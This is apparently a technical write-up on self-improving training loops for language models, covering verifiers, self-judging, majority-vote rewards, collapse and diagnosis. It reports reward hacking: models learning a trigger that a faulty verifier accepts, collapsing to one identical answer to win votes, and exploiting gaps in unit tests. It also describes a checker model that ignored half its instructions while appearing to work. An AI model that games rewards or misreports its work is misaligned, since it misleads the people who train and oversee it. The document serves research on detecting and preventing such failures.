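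Occasional use of a correct but expensive verifier can get a training loop past a plateau. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth training step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. The models kept using the trigger, and the faulty verifier eventually accepted everything they wrote. Since identical scores produce no update, the models then learned only from the correct verifier. Preventing collapse required the correct verifier on every second step.

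A developer can also retrain the verifier on answers that fooled it. Gupta and Joshi did this for a language model judge in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025). Retraining cut the average number of false positives during a GRPO run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. But a new search still found short additions that made the retrained judge accept 9–31% of wrong answers. Retraining removes the flaws the developer has already found, so a long run may need it more than once, with new gold labels for the current model's answers each time.

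*DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) trained a verifier to score written proofs and used the scores to train a model that wrote them. As the proofs became harder to check, DeepSeek used more computation to check them and retrained the verifier on the results. The system reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but that score doesn't show how much the retraining contributed. Every check can also miss the same mistake in a proof, and the verifier would then learn to accept such mistakes.

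## Loops in which the model judges its own answers

A loop with no answer key, unit tests or second model has to train on the model's own judgments of its answers. Such loops do improve models for a while. A 540-billion-parameter model, for example, gained almost eight points on grade-school word problems by training on its own most common answers. The improvement is surprising at first because the answers and the judgments come from the same weights, and by the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing can't add information that the weights don't already contain.

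The usual explanation is that a model can contain the information needed for a right answer but rarely give that answer. For example, the printed digits of a Sudoku puzzle determine its solution, but finding the solution takes work. A loop can do this work by sampling and checking answers, then train the model to give the result directly. It can't supply a fact the model was never trained on, such as someone's birthday, because the date can't be worked out from the question.

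### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process sharpening. Training moves probability onto the answers the model already rates highest. The rating could be a score the model gives when asked to judge, or a count of how often its answers agree. Their theory uses a simpler rating, the probability the model assigns to the whole text of an answer.

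Greedy decoding can miss the answer that has the highest probability even by this rating. Suppose a model begins its answer with one word 60% of the time and another word 40% of the time. After the first word, it chooses evenly among ten continuations, so each full answer has a probability of 6%. After the second word, it continues the same way 90% of the time, which gives that answer a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding picks the first word and produces a 6% answer. Eight random samples would contain the 36% answer 97% of the time, and comparing probabilities would then identify it. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is extremely hard in the worst case.

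Whether sharpening raises accuracy depends on which answer the model gives most often. Reinforcement learning on this rating with a drift penalty of strength 1 would, if optimized perfectly, square each answer's probability and rescale the results to add up to one. If a model is right 40% of the time and gives each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, squaring would raise its accuracy to 57%. In the 17 × 24 example, squaring would lower the right answer's probability from 25% to 22% and raise that of the most common mistake, 308, from 37.5% to 50%.

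### How many samples sharpening needs

The model can only learn to prefer its highest-rated answer if that answer turns up in the samples. Huang and colleagues measure how rare it is with the coverage coefficient introduced earlier, using a target that always gives the model's favourite answer:

C = average over problems of (1 / probability of the favourite answer).

If the favourite has a probability of 50% on half the problems and 1% on the other half, C is 51, and almost all of that comes from the problems at 1%.

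They then prove a lower bound for methods that can only draw answers and look up their probabilities. Suppose a method has to give the favourite answer more than half the probability on all but a share ε of the problems. (More than half is enough for greedy decoding to find it.) For some set of possible starting models, each with a coverage coefficient of at most about C, the method needs a total number of samples m of at least

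m ≥ constant × C × log(M) / (ε² × (1 + log(C/ε))),

where M is the number of models in the set. In words, the samples needed grow almost in proportion to the rarity of the favourite answers. Halving the share of failures takes nearly four times as many samples, and a larger set of possible models also raises the cost.

A simple loop comes close to this limit. It draws many answers to each problem, keeps the most probable one and trains the model to imitate it. It needs about C/ε answers per problem, up to constant factors, or 200 if C is 20 and ε is 10%. Drawing more answers only where a problem needs them reduces the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

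In some idealised settings where ratings follow a simple pattern, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid the dependence on C. It uses the ratings of answers already seen to decide where to look for better ones. Nobody knows how much this advantage carries over to real language models. The bound also concerns the model's favourite answers, which may be wrong, so a loop could meet the bound and still lose accuracy.

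Experiments suggest that a model's most probable answers are right more often than answers picked at random. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each problem from seven models on six tasks. Choosing the most probable answer beat choosing one at random in every case, and on every task it beat greedy decoding for at least one model. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 answers. Sometimes a larger sample lowered accuracy, either because a weak model's probabilities predicted correctness poorly or because the most probable answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning. Choosing the most common answer generally worked better than choosing the most probable one.

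Training on the most probable answers also helped. Phi-3.5-Mini became 19% more accurate on MATH than its greedy answers had been before training, 12% more accurate on logic questions and 2% more accurate on GSM8K. These gains are relative, and they somewhat overstate the improvement because they come from the best checkpoint in each run. They also cover only a single round.

### Larger models judge themselves better, up to a point

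In late 2024, Song and colleagues ran the broadest test of self-judging. They drew 128 answers per problem from base models (models that hadn't been through post-training) in seven families, and had each model judge each of its answers once. The table shows the results for the Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, where each model scored its answers from 1 to 10 and the researchers kept those that scored at least 8.

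| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement, grew with the computation used to train the base model. The researchers suggest it rises in proportion to the logarithm of that computation. The trend has exceptions even with this scoring method. In the Qwen-1.5 family, the relative gap was lower for the 7-billion-parameter model (5.5%) than for the 4-billion-parameter model (6.9%). Two of the three post-trained model families the researchers tested showed no clear trend.

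Part of the growth in the relative gap would appear even if larger models were no better at judging. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones has a relative gap of 3% on a problem the model solves 26% of the time, and 9% on one it solves 82% of the time. The measured rise is steeper, so the larger models probably did judge better. But the absolute gap, which is the accuracy a loop gains, stayed at two to three percentage points for models with 1.5 billion parameters or more.

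The models also overrated their own answers, and the score they gave most often was 10. Combining two checks by the same model helped somewhat. Qwen-2 1.5B's accuracy rose by 5.3 points when the researchers filtered answers by how likely the model was to call them "Correct", by 2.8 points when they filtered by score, and by 7.7 points when they kept only answers that passed both checks. But Qwen-1.5 14B's accuracy fell by 6.1 points with the first check alone and by 5.9 points with both.

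### Sudoku

Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles and found that hardly any gained from judging their own solutions, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling it in. The main exception was Qwen-2 72B, whose accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8% with filtering. Llama-3.1 70B went from 1.7% to 7.2%, and Qwen-1.5 72B from 2.0% to 3.3%. Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B got slightly worse.

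The researchers' post hoc explanation is that the models' training data contained many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudoku grids. A particular model can therefore be bad at checking a problem that is easy to check in principle. A short program could mark all of these grids perfectly, so a developer who let the model judge them would be using a less accurate verifier than necessary.

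Newer models still judge their own moves more accurately in some games than in others. *S³Gym* (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, play seven text games and score each of their own moves without seeing the true scores. On a chess-like task that requires predicting the exact positions of several pieces, the models' scores matched the true scores on whether a move had earned any points only 49.6% of the time. Agreement was 82–88% on five other games, but most moves in those games earn nothing, so high agreement is easy to reach.

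In another of the benchmark's experiments, Qwen3-8B trained for 19 epochs on play that it had judged itself. Its score on a game of trust and betrayal rose from 0 to a peak of 30. Its score stayed at zero on three games, made small or temporary gains on two, and fell from 23 to 6 on a version of *Plants vs. Zombies*. Bad judging may not have caused that fall, because the practice games had easier rules than the test games. In separate runs where models reused their experience without training, how accurately they judged had almost no correlation with how much they later improved. This is only weak evidence that accurate judging doesn't matter, because each score came from just three games and was very noisy.

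### Factual questions

Song and colleagues found that models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers to factual questions. They tested the models on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The Qwen-2 models answered between 7% and 41% correctly, yet filtering their answers by their own verdicts changed accuracy by less than one point. Across all the model families, the change ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.8. The researchers' explanation is that recognising a right answer takes the same knowledge as producing it.

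*The Future of Facts* tested this explanation by controlling what the models had learned. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. With more training they could do both, although the gap never closed completely for one small model. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. The gap therefore appears when a model has only partly learned a fact or has begun to forget it.

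The same pattern appeared in commercial models. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right final score for 50% of a sample of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score and asked whether it was right, the model accepted 80% of the true scores and 12% of the false ones. The gain formula suggests that, at these rates, filtering could raise accuracy from 50% to 87%.

A real loop would probably gain much less. The researchers made up the false scores, and a model is more likely to judge its own mistakes correct. The 50% is also an average over games. If the model always gives the right score for half of them and never for the other half, its answers to any single game are all right or all wrong, and choosing among them doesn't help. *The Future of Facts* shows that the near-zero result has exceptions, but not that a loop can use them to improve a model, because it didn't test filtering or training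 on a model's own answers.

Self-judgment can also fail when facts change. After the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models stated the new answer but still accepted both the old and new answers. A loop that relied on such a model's judgments would not filter out the outdated answer if it appeared among the samples.

### Why the gain runs out after a few rounds

Song and colleagues also ran the full loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each round, the current model judged its own answers and trained on those it accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. On MATH, this took four rounds. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged by the probability of the word "Correct", it took only one round.

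When the gap reaches zero, the model generates only answers that it accepts, so any remaining mistakes are ones it fails to detect.

Over the rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, meaning its coverage shrank. When the researchers repeated the experiment with two other verifiers, pass@k at large k fell with Qwen-1.5 72B as the judge but not with gold labels. They conclude that an imperfect judge lets the model settle on wrong answers to some questions, which displace rare correct ones.

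This comparison separates the effect of the judge from the effect of training, but it involves one model, an easy set of problems and a few rounds. Coverage can also fall with gold labels, as it did in the B-STaR experiments when the loop used only an answer key.

### When majority voting helps

Majority-vote reward is the most popular way to train without labels. The loop samples a group of answers to each problem, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards every answer that matches it. This method needs no judging prompt and adds almost no computation to reinforcement learning, which already samples groups of answers.

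The vote gives a correct answer key for a problem only when the model's most common answer is right. Even if the model is right only 30% of the time, the right answer will usually win the vote in a large sample, provided the mistakes are spread over many different answers. Voting fails when the model makes the same mistake more often than it finds the right answer, as it does with 308.

The vote is less predictable when two answers are almost equally common. If a model gives the right answer 55% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer wins in 62% of groups of nine, and the wrong answer wins and is rewarded in the other 38%. On average, training still favours the right answer, but a few unlucky groups early on could make the wrong answer more common than the right one, and the loop would then reinforce it.

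If the model learned every problem separately, training could raise pass@1 only to the accuracy of the starting model's majority votes. Any further gain has to come from learning on one problem that helps with another. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that training on wrong majority votes can still improve reasoning, so the model learns more from an accepted solution than its answer.

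### Early success and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tested majority-vote reward in May 2025 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, drawing 32 answers to each problem. They trained the model separately on three collections of competition problems and tested it on problems from other competitions. When trained on two of the collections, it roughly doubled its starting accuracy and did about as well as a model trained with correct answers.

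The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did in training with correct answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at three-quarters of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. Accuracy collapsed similarly on one of the easier collections when training continued for more than two passes through the problems.

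After the collapse, the model wrote an almost random string of text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This earned the highest possible reward because all the answers in every group agreed. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell.

The votes may not account for all of the early gains, because the same Qwen model also improved when its answers were marked at random.

Three changes prevented or delayed the collapse:

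- The researchers stopped training at the peak. Correct answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, or about 174, were enough to find it, and accuracy on the other tests peaked at almost the same step.
- They took the majority votes from the starting model and kept them fixed. Giving the same answer to every problem then earns very little. Training was much more stable and about as effective as with fresh votes.
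- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. The model kept improving over three passes and came close to the result of using correct answers to the whole collection. Choosing the problems on which the starting model agreed with itself most often worked as well as choosing by its true success rate, and needed no labels.

Fixed votes can still be wrong, so the model may learn the starting model's mistakes, but the votes can't become less accurate as training proceeds. The third remedy works because agreement is a better sign of correctness on easy problems, but it keeps the model from training on the problems where it has most to learn.

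Training on a small set of problems is also safer, and *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports the same. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, it settled on one answer to each. Its sampled answers to each problem then all agreed, so the updates stopped before it learned to give one answer to every problem. The trained model did only modestly better than a majority vote taken without this training.

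### Three regimes of exploration

Even without a universal answer, majority voting can remove the right answer to a problem from the samples. Developers try to prevent this with exploration, which is any training term that keeps the model's answers spread out. They usually set the term's strength by trial and error, but *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) works out how strong it has to be.

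Their simplest model has one problem with n possible answers. The reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and exploration of strength c pulls the answers towards equal probability. Suppose the leading answer has probability L and each of the others has probability q.

1. The reward pushes the leader's score up by L(1 − L)(L − q).
2. Exploration pulls it down by c(L − 1/n).
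3. Since L − q equals n/(n − 1) times L − 1/n, the two balance when c = n/(n − 1) × L(1 − L).
4. The right side equals 1/n when all the answers are equally likely. It peaks at n/(4(n − 1)), when the leader has half the probability.

With ten possible answers, these two values are 0.10 and 0.28. If c is below 0.10, the model always ends up favouring one answer, almost always the one that was most common at the start. If c is above 0.28, the model always ends up spread evenly over all ten. Between the two, the result depends on the starting point. A model whose leading answer starts at 20% needs a c above 0.18 to stay spread out, while one whose leading answer starts at 50% needs a c above 0.28. Keeping the answers spread out therefore takes less exploration early in training.

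Majority-vote reward has the same three regimes, but with higher boundaries. For ten answers and groups of 16, the boundaries are 0.36 and 0.77. In this model, raising the sampling temperature changes how fast the answers collapse, but not whether they do.

### How large a bonus for rare answers has to be

A common form of exploration gives each answer a bonus of −log(share of the group that gave it), multiplied by a strength c. The threshold follows from a group that has almost collapsed, in which G − 1 answers agree and one differs:

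1. The common answer gets 1 for winning the vote, plus a small bonus of c × log(G/(G − 1)).
2. The odd one out gets no reward for agreement and a bonus of c × log(G).
3. The odd one out comes out ahead if c × log(G − 1) is greater than 1.

The bonus therefore stops the collapse when c exceeds 1/log(G − 1), where log is the natural logarithm. This assumes the loop adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If it adds the bonus afterwards, the division has already magnified the reward for agreement, so the bonus has to be larger.

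| Answers per group | Threshold if added before the division | If added after, to keep varied answers varied | If added after, to undo a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 1.95 |

These calculations assume one problem on which the answers other than the leader are equally common, but they predicted the behaviour of a real model quite well. Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with majority-vote reward on 128 MATH-500 problems, drawing eight answers to each. They counted a problem as collapsed when one final answer made up at least 95% of the samples that had an answer. Without a bonus, 66–79% of the problems on which the model hadn't already nearly settled on one answer collapsed within 200 steps. A bonus of 0.6 reduced this to 2% or less in all six runs when applied before the division,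 but left it at 62–77% when applied after. By varying the strength, they placed the first threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 and the second between 1.2 and 1.8.

Preventing the collapse kept more right answers among the samples. Pass@32 was 71.0% with the bonus and 56.1% without it. But the bonus also removed most of the training's gain in pass@1. Majority voting alone raised pass@1 from the untrained model's 35.4% to 48.1%, while with the bonus it reached only 36.5%.

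The alternatives are useful only if something can choose between them. When a separately trained reward model chose from 32 answers, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it. The same reward model reached 60.3% when choosing from the starting model's answers. For a developer who had this reward model, training on majority votes would therefore have lowered accuracy, with or without the bonus. However, the test put majority voting at a disadvantage, because the researchers had chosen the problems so that the starting model's most common answer was wrong on half of them.

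### Why exploration can't choose the right answer

Majority voting and the usual forms of exploration depend only on how common each answer is, so swapping the labels "408" and "308" would just swap their results. Hwang and Hwang prove that training of this kind never changes the order of the answers in their model.

A less probable answer can't overtake a more probable one, because the two would first have to become equally probable, and equally probable answers get the same push and stay equal. If the model starts with 308 more probable than 408, exploration can keep 408 at 25% or even raise it until the two are nearly equal, but it can't make 408 the more probable answer.

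Real training can break this rule by chance, because a small group of sampled answers may happen to contain more right answers than wrong ones, and because training on other problems changes the same weights. In a test with multiple-choice questions, the model's answers to some questions collapsed onto one letter and later switched to another. The reward does not make such changes more likely to lead to the right answer, although skills learned on problems where the majority is right may help on others.

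### Outside inputs that break the circle

To correct a wrong majority answer, a loop needs a check from outside the model that scores right and wrong answers differently. An answer key, unit tests, a proof checker or the program that marks Sudoku grids can do this on any problem where at least one sample is right.

A less reliable judge can be enough when it is combined with voting. In the 17 × 24 example, 308 is 1.5 times as common as 408. If a judge accepts 70% of the answers of 408 and 40% of the answers of 308, then 408 becomes the most common accepted answer, with 17.5% of the original samples against 15%. The judge's acceptance rate for 408 only has to be more than 1.5 times its rate for 308. Its average FPR could be misleading, because a judge that also overlooks dropped carries would leave 308 as the most common accepted answer. A judge whose mistakes differ from the model's is therefore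 more useful than one that is slightly more accurate overall.

A small set of gold labels can show when to stop, as labels for 1% of the DAPO problems did, or reveal that the model's own ratings are worse than chance, but it can't identify the right answer to a problem outside the set.

Missing facts have to come from documents, search results or people. *The Future of Facts* points out that a model with access to documents still has to judge which ones to believe, and that models write a growing share of those documents.

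Some additions to a loop bring in no new evidence about which answers are right, such as a second judging prompt, votes from an earlier copy of the model, a higher temperature or more problems without reference answers. They can help the loop extract more of what the model already contains, or stop it from drifting. But if the model is confidently and consistently wrong about a problem, the loop will usually repeat the mistake even with these additions.

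## Finding which limit has stopped a loop

When a loop stops improving, its accuracy curve looks much the same whether the samples contain too few right answers, the verifier fails to pick them out, or training fails to teach them to the model. Four scores can usually tell these causes apart. The developer measures all four on the same held-out problems, which have gold labels and which the loop never trains on:

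1. Pass@1 before the round.
2. Pass@k, with k set to the number of answers the loop draws per problem.
3. Best-of-k, the accuracy of the one answer that the loop's own verifier picks from those k.
4. Pass@1 after training on the round.

The table gives the scores for three invented loops. Its last three columns show gains over the starting pass@1: the most that choosing among the samples could add, what the verifier adds, and what remains after training.

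| Invented loop | Pass@1 before | Pass@k | Best-of-k | Pass@1 after | Possible gain | Verifier's gain | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier-limited | 40% | 72% | 45% | 44% | 32 | 5 | 4 |
| Sample-limited | 40% | 44% | 43% | 43% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Update-limited | 40% | 72% | 65% | 42% | 32 | 25 | 2 |

In the verifier-limited loop, the model produces plenty of right answers, but the verifier misses most of them. In the sample-limited loop, even a perfect verifier could add only one more point. In the update-limited loop, the verifier chooses well, but the model learns almost nothing from its choices. Chen and colleagues observe in their survey that loops with more reliable verifiers have improved more, so it makes sense to check the verifier first when a language model does the judging.

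Several things can distort this comparison. Lucky guesses inflate pass@k, which can make a sample-limited loop look verifier-limited. If the gold labels come from the same answer key that the loop uses, best-of-k equals pass@k by definition, and mistakes in the key stay hidden. Small differences may also be noise, since a best-of-k score near 45% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

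A GRPO loop takes small steps, so it will look update-limited after almost any single round. It's fairer to compare best-of-k at the start of a block of rounds with pass@1 at the end. The trained model should also be tested on the training problems. If it has improved on those but not on the held-out problems, the training set needs more varied problems. If it has improved on neither, the update is too weak or faulty.

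### Swapping one part at a time

Before changing anything, the developer should check that the loop was running properly. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trained a small model as the model searched for better programs. In one run, the best score stopped rising for several updates while 167 requests to an outside service failed, which left fewer candidates to choose from. Progress resumed at update 27.

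If the loop is sound, each diagnosis predicts what will happen when the developer replaces one part and repeats the round from the same checkpoint with the same number of training answers.

Replacing the verifier's labels with gold labels tests whether the verifier is the limit. This raises the accuracy of the chosen answers to pass@k, a gain of 27 points in the verifier-limited loop, 7 in the update-limited loop and 1 in the sample-limited loop. Song and colleagues used this test to show that their judge caused coverage to shrink.

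A developer can test whether the sampler is the limit by swapping in another model's samples. The other model should have about the same pass@1 but solve different problems. If it is much stronger, imitating its answers would help even with a useless verifier, and the developer would learn little about the loop's own samples. The developer also needs to remeasure the verifier's error rates on the new answers.

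To test the training step, the developer trains on more accepted answers, or for longer on the same ones, and checks whether pass@1 moves towards best-of-k. The update-limited loop could recover up to 23 points this way, and the other two could recover at most one. These limits are rough because learning on one problem can help with another.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *VeriFine*, ran something close to a verifier swap on a model that explains and plans driving decisions. They trained it three times from the same starting point and with the same budget, each time with a judge that they had improved with human help. The model scored 60.6 on a fixed evaluation before training, and 67.3, 70.6 and 71.6 after the three runs. The judge also chose the training examples, so better practice material may explain part of the gain. But the first judge was clearly flawed, because its scores had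 a correlation of 0.72 with people's scores on the first test cases and only 0.07 on harder cases collected later. Refining the judge raised the correlation on the harder cases to 0.74.

If more data doesn't help an update-limited loop, the training software may be the cause. Large reinforcement learning runs often use one program to write the answers and another to calculate the updates, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, found that a single such token could trigger a collapse, for example one with a probability above 0.4 in the sampling program and about 0.01 in the training program. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports that this mismatch is often the earliest sign of a collapse. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the mismatch changes during training,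 and its method lowers the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer.

### When both limits bind

Fixing one limit may bring no visible gain if the other is just as tight. For example, under Xu and colleagues' formula for choosing between two answers, if only 4% of pairs contain one good answer and one bad, raising the verifier's success rate on those pairs from 55% to 100% gains 1.8 percentage points.

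The table gives the total gain over random choice, in points, for four invented combinations.

| Share of pairs that are mixed | Verifier right in 55% of them | Verifier always right |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.2 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 20 |

On a test with a standard error of two points, a developer who fixed only the sampler or only the verifier would probably not detect a gain and might undo a useful change. Fixing both would gain 20 points. Based on the four scores, the samples would first appear to be the limit, because choosing perfectly among them could add only two points. Once the samples improved, the verifier would appear to be the limit, so the developer should repeat the comparison after each fix. Testing all four combinations before training also takes little compute. The developer can draw answers with the old and new samplers and mark each set with the old and new verifiers.

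### The solver-verifier gap model

It would help to know where a loop will level off before running all the rounds. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, propose a formula for the whole curve of capability over training. They measure capability by uncertainty, the −log of the probability the model gives to the full text of an answer, so lower uncertainty counts as higher capability. The solver's uncertainty, S, is the average for a randomly sampled answer. The verifier's uncertainty, V, is the average for the answer the model selects from 16 samples after judging them itself.

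1. The gap is G = S − V.
2. The gap drives improvement. S falls at a rate of α(kG − b) and V at a rate of β(kG − b), where α, β, k and b are constants fitted to the run.
3. They assume that α is larger than β, so the solver catches up with the verifier and the gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k.
4. With D for the amount by which the gap shrinks in total, the solver's uncertainty is

S(t) = final S + α/(α − β) × D × e^(−rt), where r = k(α − β)

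and t counts passes through the training problems.

Suppose the gap starts at 20 and ends at 4, and α is three times β. D is then 16, so the solver's uncertainty falls by 24 and the verifier's by 8. If r is 0.3, half of the remaining improvement happens every 2.3 passes. A larger starting gap lowers the final uncertainty. If the verifier improved as fast as the solver, the gap would never shrink, and improvement would never plateau in the model.

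Sun and colleagues trained four small models, including Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, for ten passes on mathematics problems. The exponential curve explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the training problems rose from 30% to 45% on MATH and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K.

Sun and colleagues suggest fitting the curve to the first few passes and using it to decide how long to train. For example, if three equally spaced accuracy measurements are 40%, 52% and 58%, the second gain is half the first. If the gains keep halving, the remaining ones add up to 6 points and the limit is 64%. But the forecast is very sensitive to noise. A third measurement of 57% would put the limit at 61%, and one of 59% would put it at 69%. Sun and colleagues fitted whole runs and did not report using earlier passes to forecast later ones, so nobody should rely on the method until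 someone has tested it that way.

### Testing the gap model's assumptions

The good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, since almost any curve that drops quickly and then flattens would fit a smooth decline. Training also directly minimises the verifier's uncertainty, so this uncertainty should fall even if the verifier chooses badly. A model that had collapsed to one fixed answer for every problem would have almost no uncertainty, and so would get a high capability score from the formula.

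For most combinations of model and dataset, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell. The exception was Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, where the correlation was slightly positive, at about 0.17. After several passes, its accuracy and uncertainty both fell, possibly because the model had become confident in wrong answers.

When Llama-3.2-3B trained on GSM8K, the answers the verifier selected became less accurate, and after eight passes they were right less often than randomly chosen ones. Sun and colleagues suspect that their selection rule favoured long, repetitive answers.

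The formula also assumes that the rate of change depends only on the current gap, not on how the run reached it. Sun and colleagues tested this 16 times by adding the previous gap to the equation. The added term was significant in one test, about what chance would produce. But with so few measurements per run, these tests could easily miss a real effect.

The gap's main weakness for diagnosis is that it mixes the two limits. It can close because the judge can no longer tell answers apart or because the answers have become alike, and pass@k at large k did fall slightly during training. Replacing some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3 raised final accuracy on MATH by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, where DeepSeek-V3 was only a few points better than the self-trained models, the replacement made almost no difference or slightly lowered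 accuracy. This test changed both the samples and the selection, so it doesn't show which of them was the limit on MATH.

### A loop that rose and collapsed

An exponential approach to a plateau can't describe a run that gets worse. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (June 2026), Jianzhe Lin of Meta used REINFORCE to train Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming problems, with unit tests as the verifier. REINFORCE is a simpler relative of GRPO that doesn't subtract the group's mean from the marks. In one run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200.

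Each of those readings came from 16 answers to a single randomly chosen problem, so 81% means that 13 of 16 programs passed. An easy problem at step 50 could explain much of the peak, but a long stretch near zero is less likely to be due to chance.

Lin then ran repeated trials in which each model trained for ten blocks of 20 steps. The early-stopping rule carried forward the best checkpoint from each block and ended the next block three steps after the point where the previous one had peaked.

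| Training | Final pass@1, 3B model | Final pass@1, 7B model | 95% interval, 7B | Runs, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9% | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | 6.8% | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | not reported | 17.0% | 0–28.1% | 3 |

Early stopping and GRPO each nearly doubled the 7B model's final score, and early stopping used about 55% as much computing time. Combining them didn't reliably help. Two of the three combined runs ended slightly above the matching GRPO runs, but the third dropped from about 33% to zero in its last block.

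None of these averages beats the 25.0% that the untrained 7B model scored in a separate held-out test, so the remedies may only have limited the damage. The size of the damage is also uncertain, because the results varied between problem sets. After five blocks of REINFORCE, the 7B models scored 12.3% on one set, compared with 37.7% for an untrained 32-billion-parameter model. On another set, they scored 41.5% and the larger model scored 34.2%.

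Within a block, the average drop from the highest reading to the last was 17.6 points with REINFORCE and 16.5 with GRPO. Lin concludes that GRPO doesn't prevent the collapse within each block and mainly helps the model carry its gains into the next block. But the highest of 20 noisy readings will exceed the last one even if the model never changes, so some of this drop is noise. Noise also affects a test in which Lin restarted training from steps 50, 100 and 150 of the long run. The final readings were 81%, 77% and 0%, but the averages over the 20 new steps were 27%, 31% and 24%.

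### Diversity, the verifier or the optimiser?

Lin blames the collapse on a loss of diversity, in which the model settles on a few brittle patterns and overwrites its wider programming ability. The experiments tracked only pass@1, so they can't confirm this, and the 4% fall in diversity mentioned earlier appears to come from an illustrative example in the paper. A loss of diversity would also normally stop a loop rather than reverse it, because identical answers leave little for training to select from.

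The drop in reward doesn't fit the usual kind of verifier failure either. If the model had learned to exploit gaps in the unit tests, its reward would have stayed high while its true accuracy fell. The tests could have started rejecting good programs, for instance because longer answers hit a length limit, but the paper has no gold labels to check this.

That leaves the optimiser as the most likely cause. Changing the update rule while keeping the same problems, tests and learning rate raised the 7B model's final score by nine points. In an earlier comparison, penalties for drifting from the starting model did not prevent the collapse. But Lin does not report gradient sizes, answer lengths or the mismatch between the sampling and training software, any of which could have settled the question. Reading a few hundred answers from a collapsed checkpoint would also help. Garbled text would suggest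 a problem with the optimiser, correct programs marked wrong would suggest a problem with the verifier, and near-identical programs would suggest lost diversity.

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a failure that is easier to diagnose. Over four rounds, the loop's internal reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66, while scores on outside tests collapsed after the second round. This combination suggests that verifier accuracy was the limit. In the fifth round, all four answers in each group became nearly identical, so the updates shrank to almost nothing and the loop had reached the diversity limit as well.

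### What to log each round

- The four scores on the same held-out problems, broken down by difficulty.
- The verifier's TPR and FPR within each problem, measured on the current model's answers. The held-out samples already have gold labels, so this costs little. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a language model that checked the diversity of training data before each update. Its operators trusted it because it always returned a score, but it was ignoring half of its instructions.
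- The average reward, and the share of groups in which the verifier accepts every answer or none.
- Token entropy, and the number of different methods among right answers to a fixed set of problems.
- Answer length, and the shares of answers that the software cuts off or can't read.
- The size of the updates, and the largest difference between the sampling and training programs' probabilities for the same token.
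- The drift from the original model as well as from the previous round's. In *Deep Research as Rubric*, drift from the previous round kept shrinking while the outside scores collapsed.
- The number of answers the loop asked for and the number it received.

*What Broke & Why* reports that in most failing runs, figures like these give warning 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks, and it advises setting thresholds for them before the run starts. Scoring the starting model several times with fresh samples shows how far each figure moves by chance.

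### When to stop, roll back or change a part

Zhou and colleagues decide when to improve their driving judge by measuring the average recent change in score on a fixed set of problems and the difference between that change and the change in the judge's reward. If the judge's reward rises by six points while the score on the fixed set rises by half a point, the judge is probably rewarding something other than better answers. If neither changes, the judge may be fine and the samples or the update may be at fault. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more automatic approach, in which the model practises checking its own answers whenever its progress stalls.

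| What the log shows | What to do |
|---|---|
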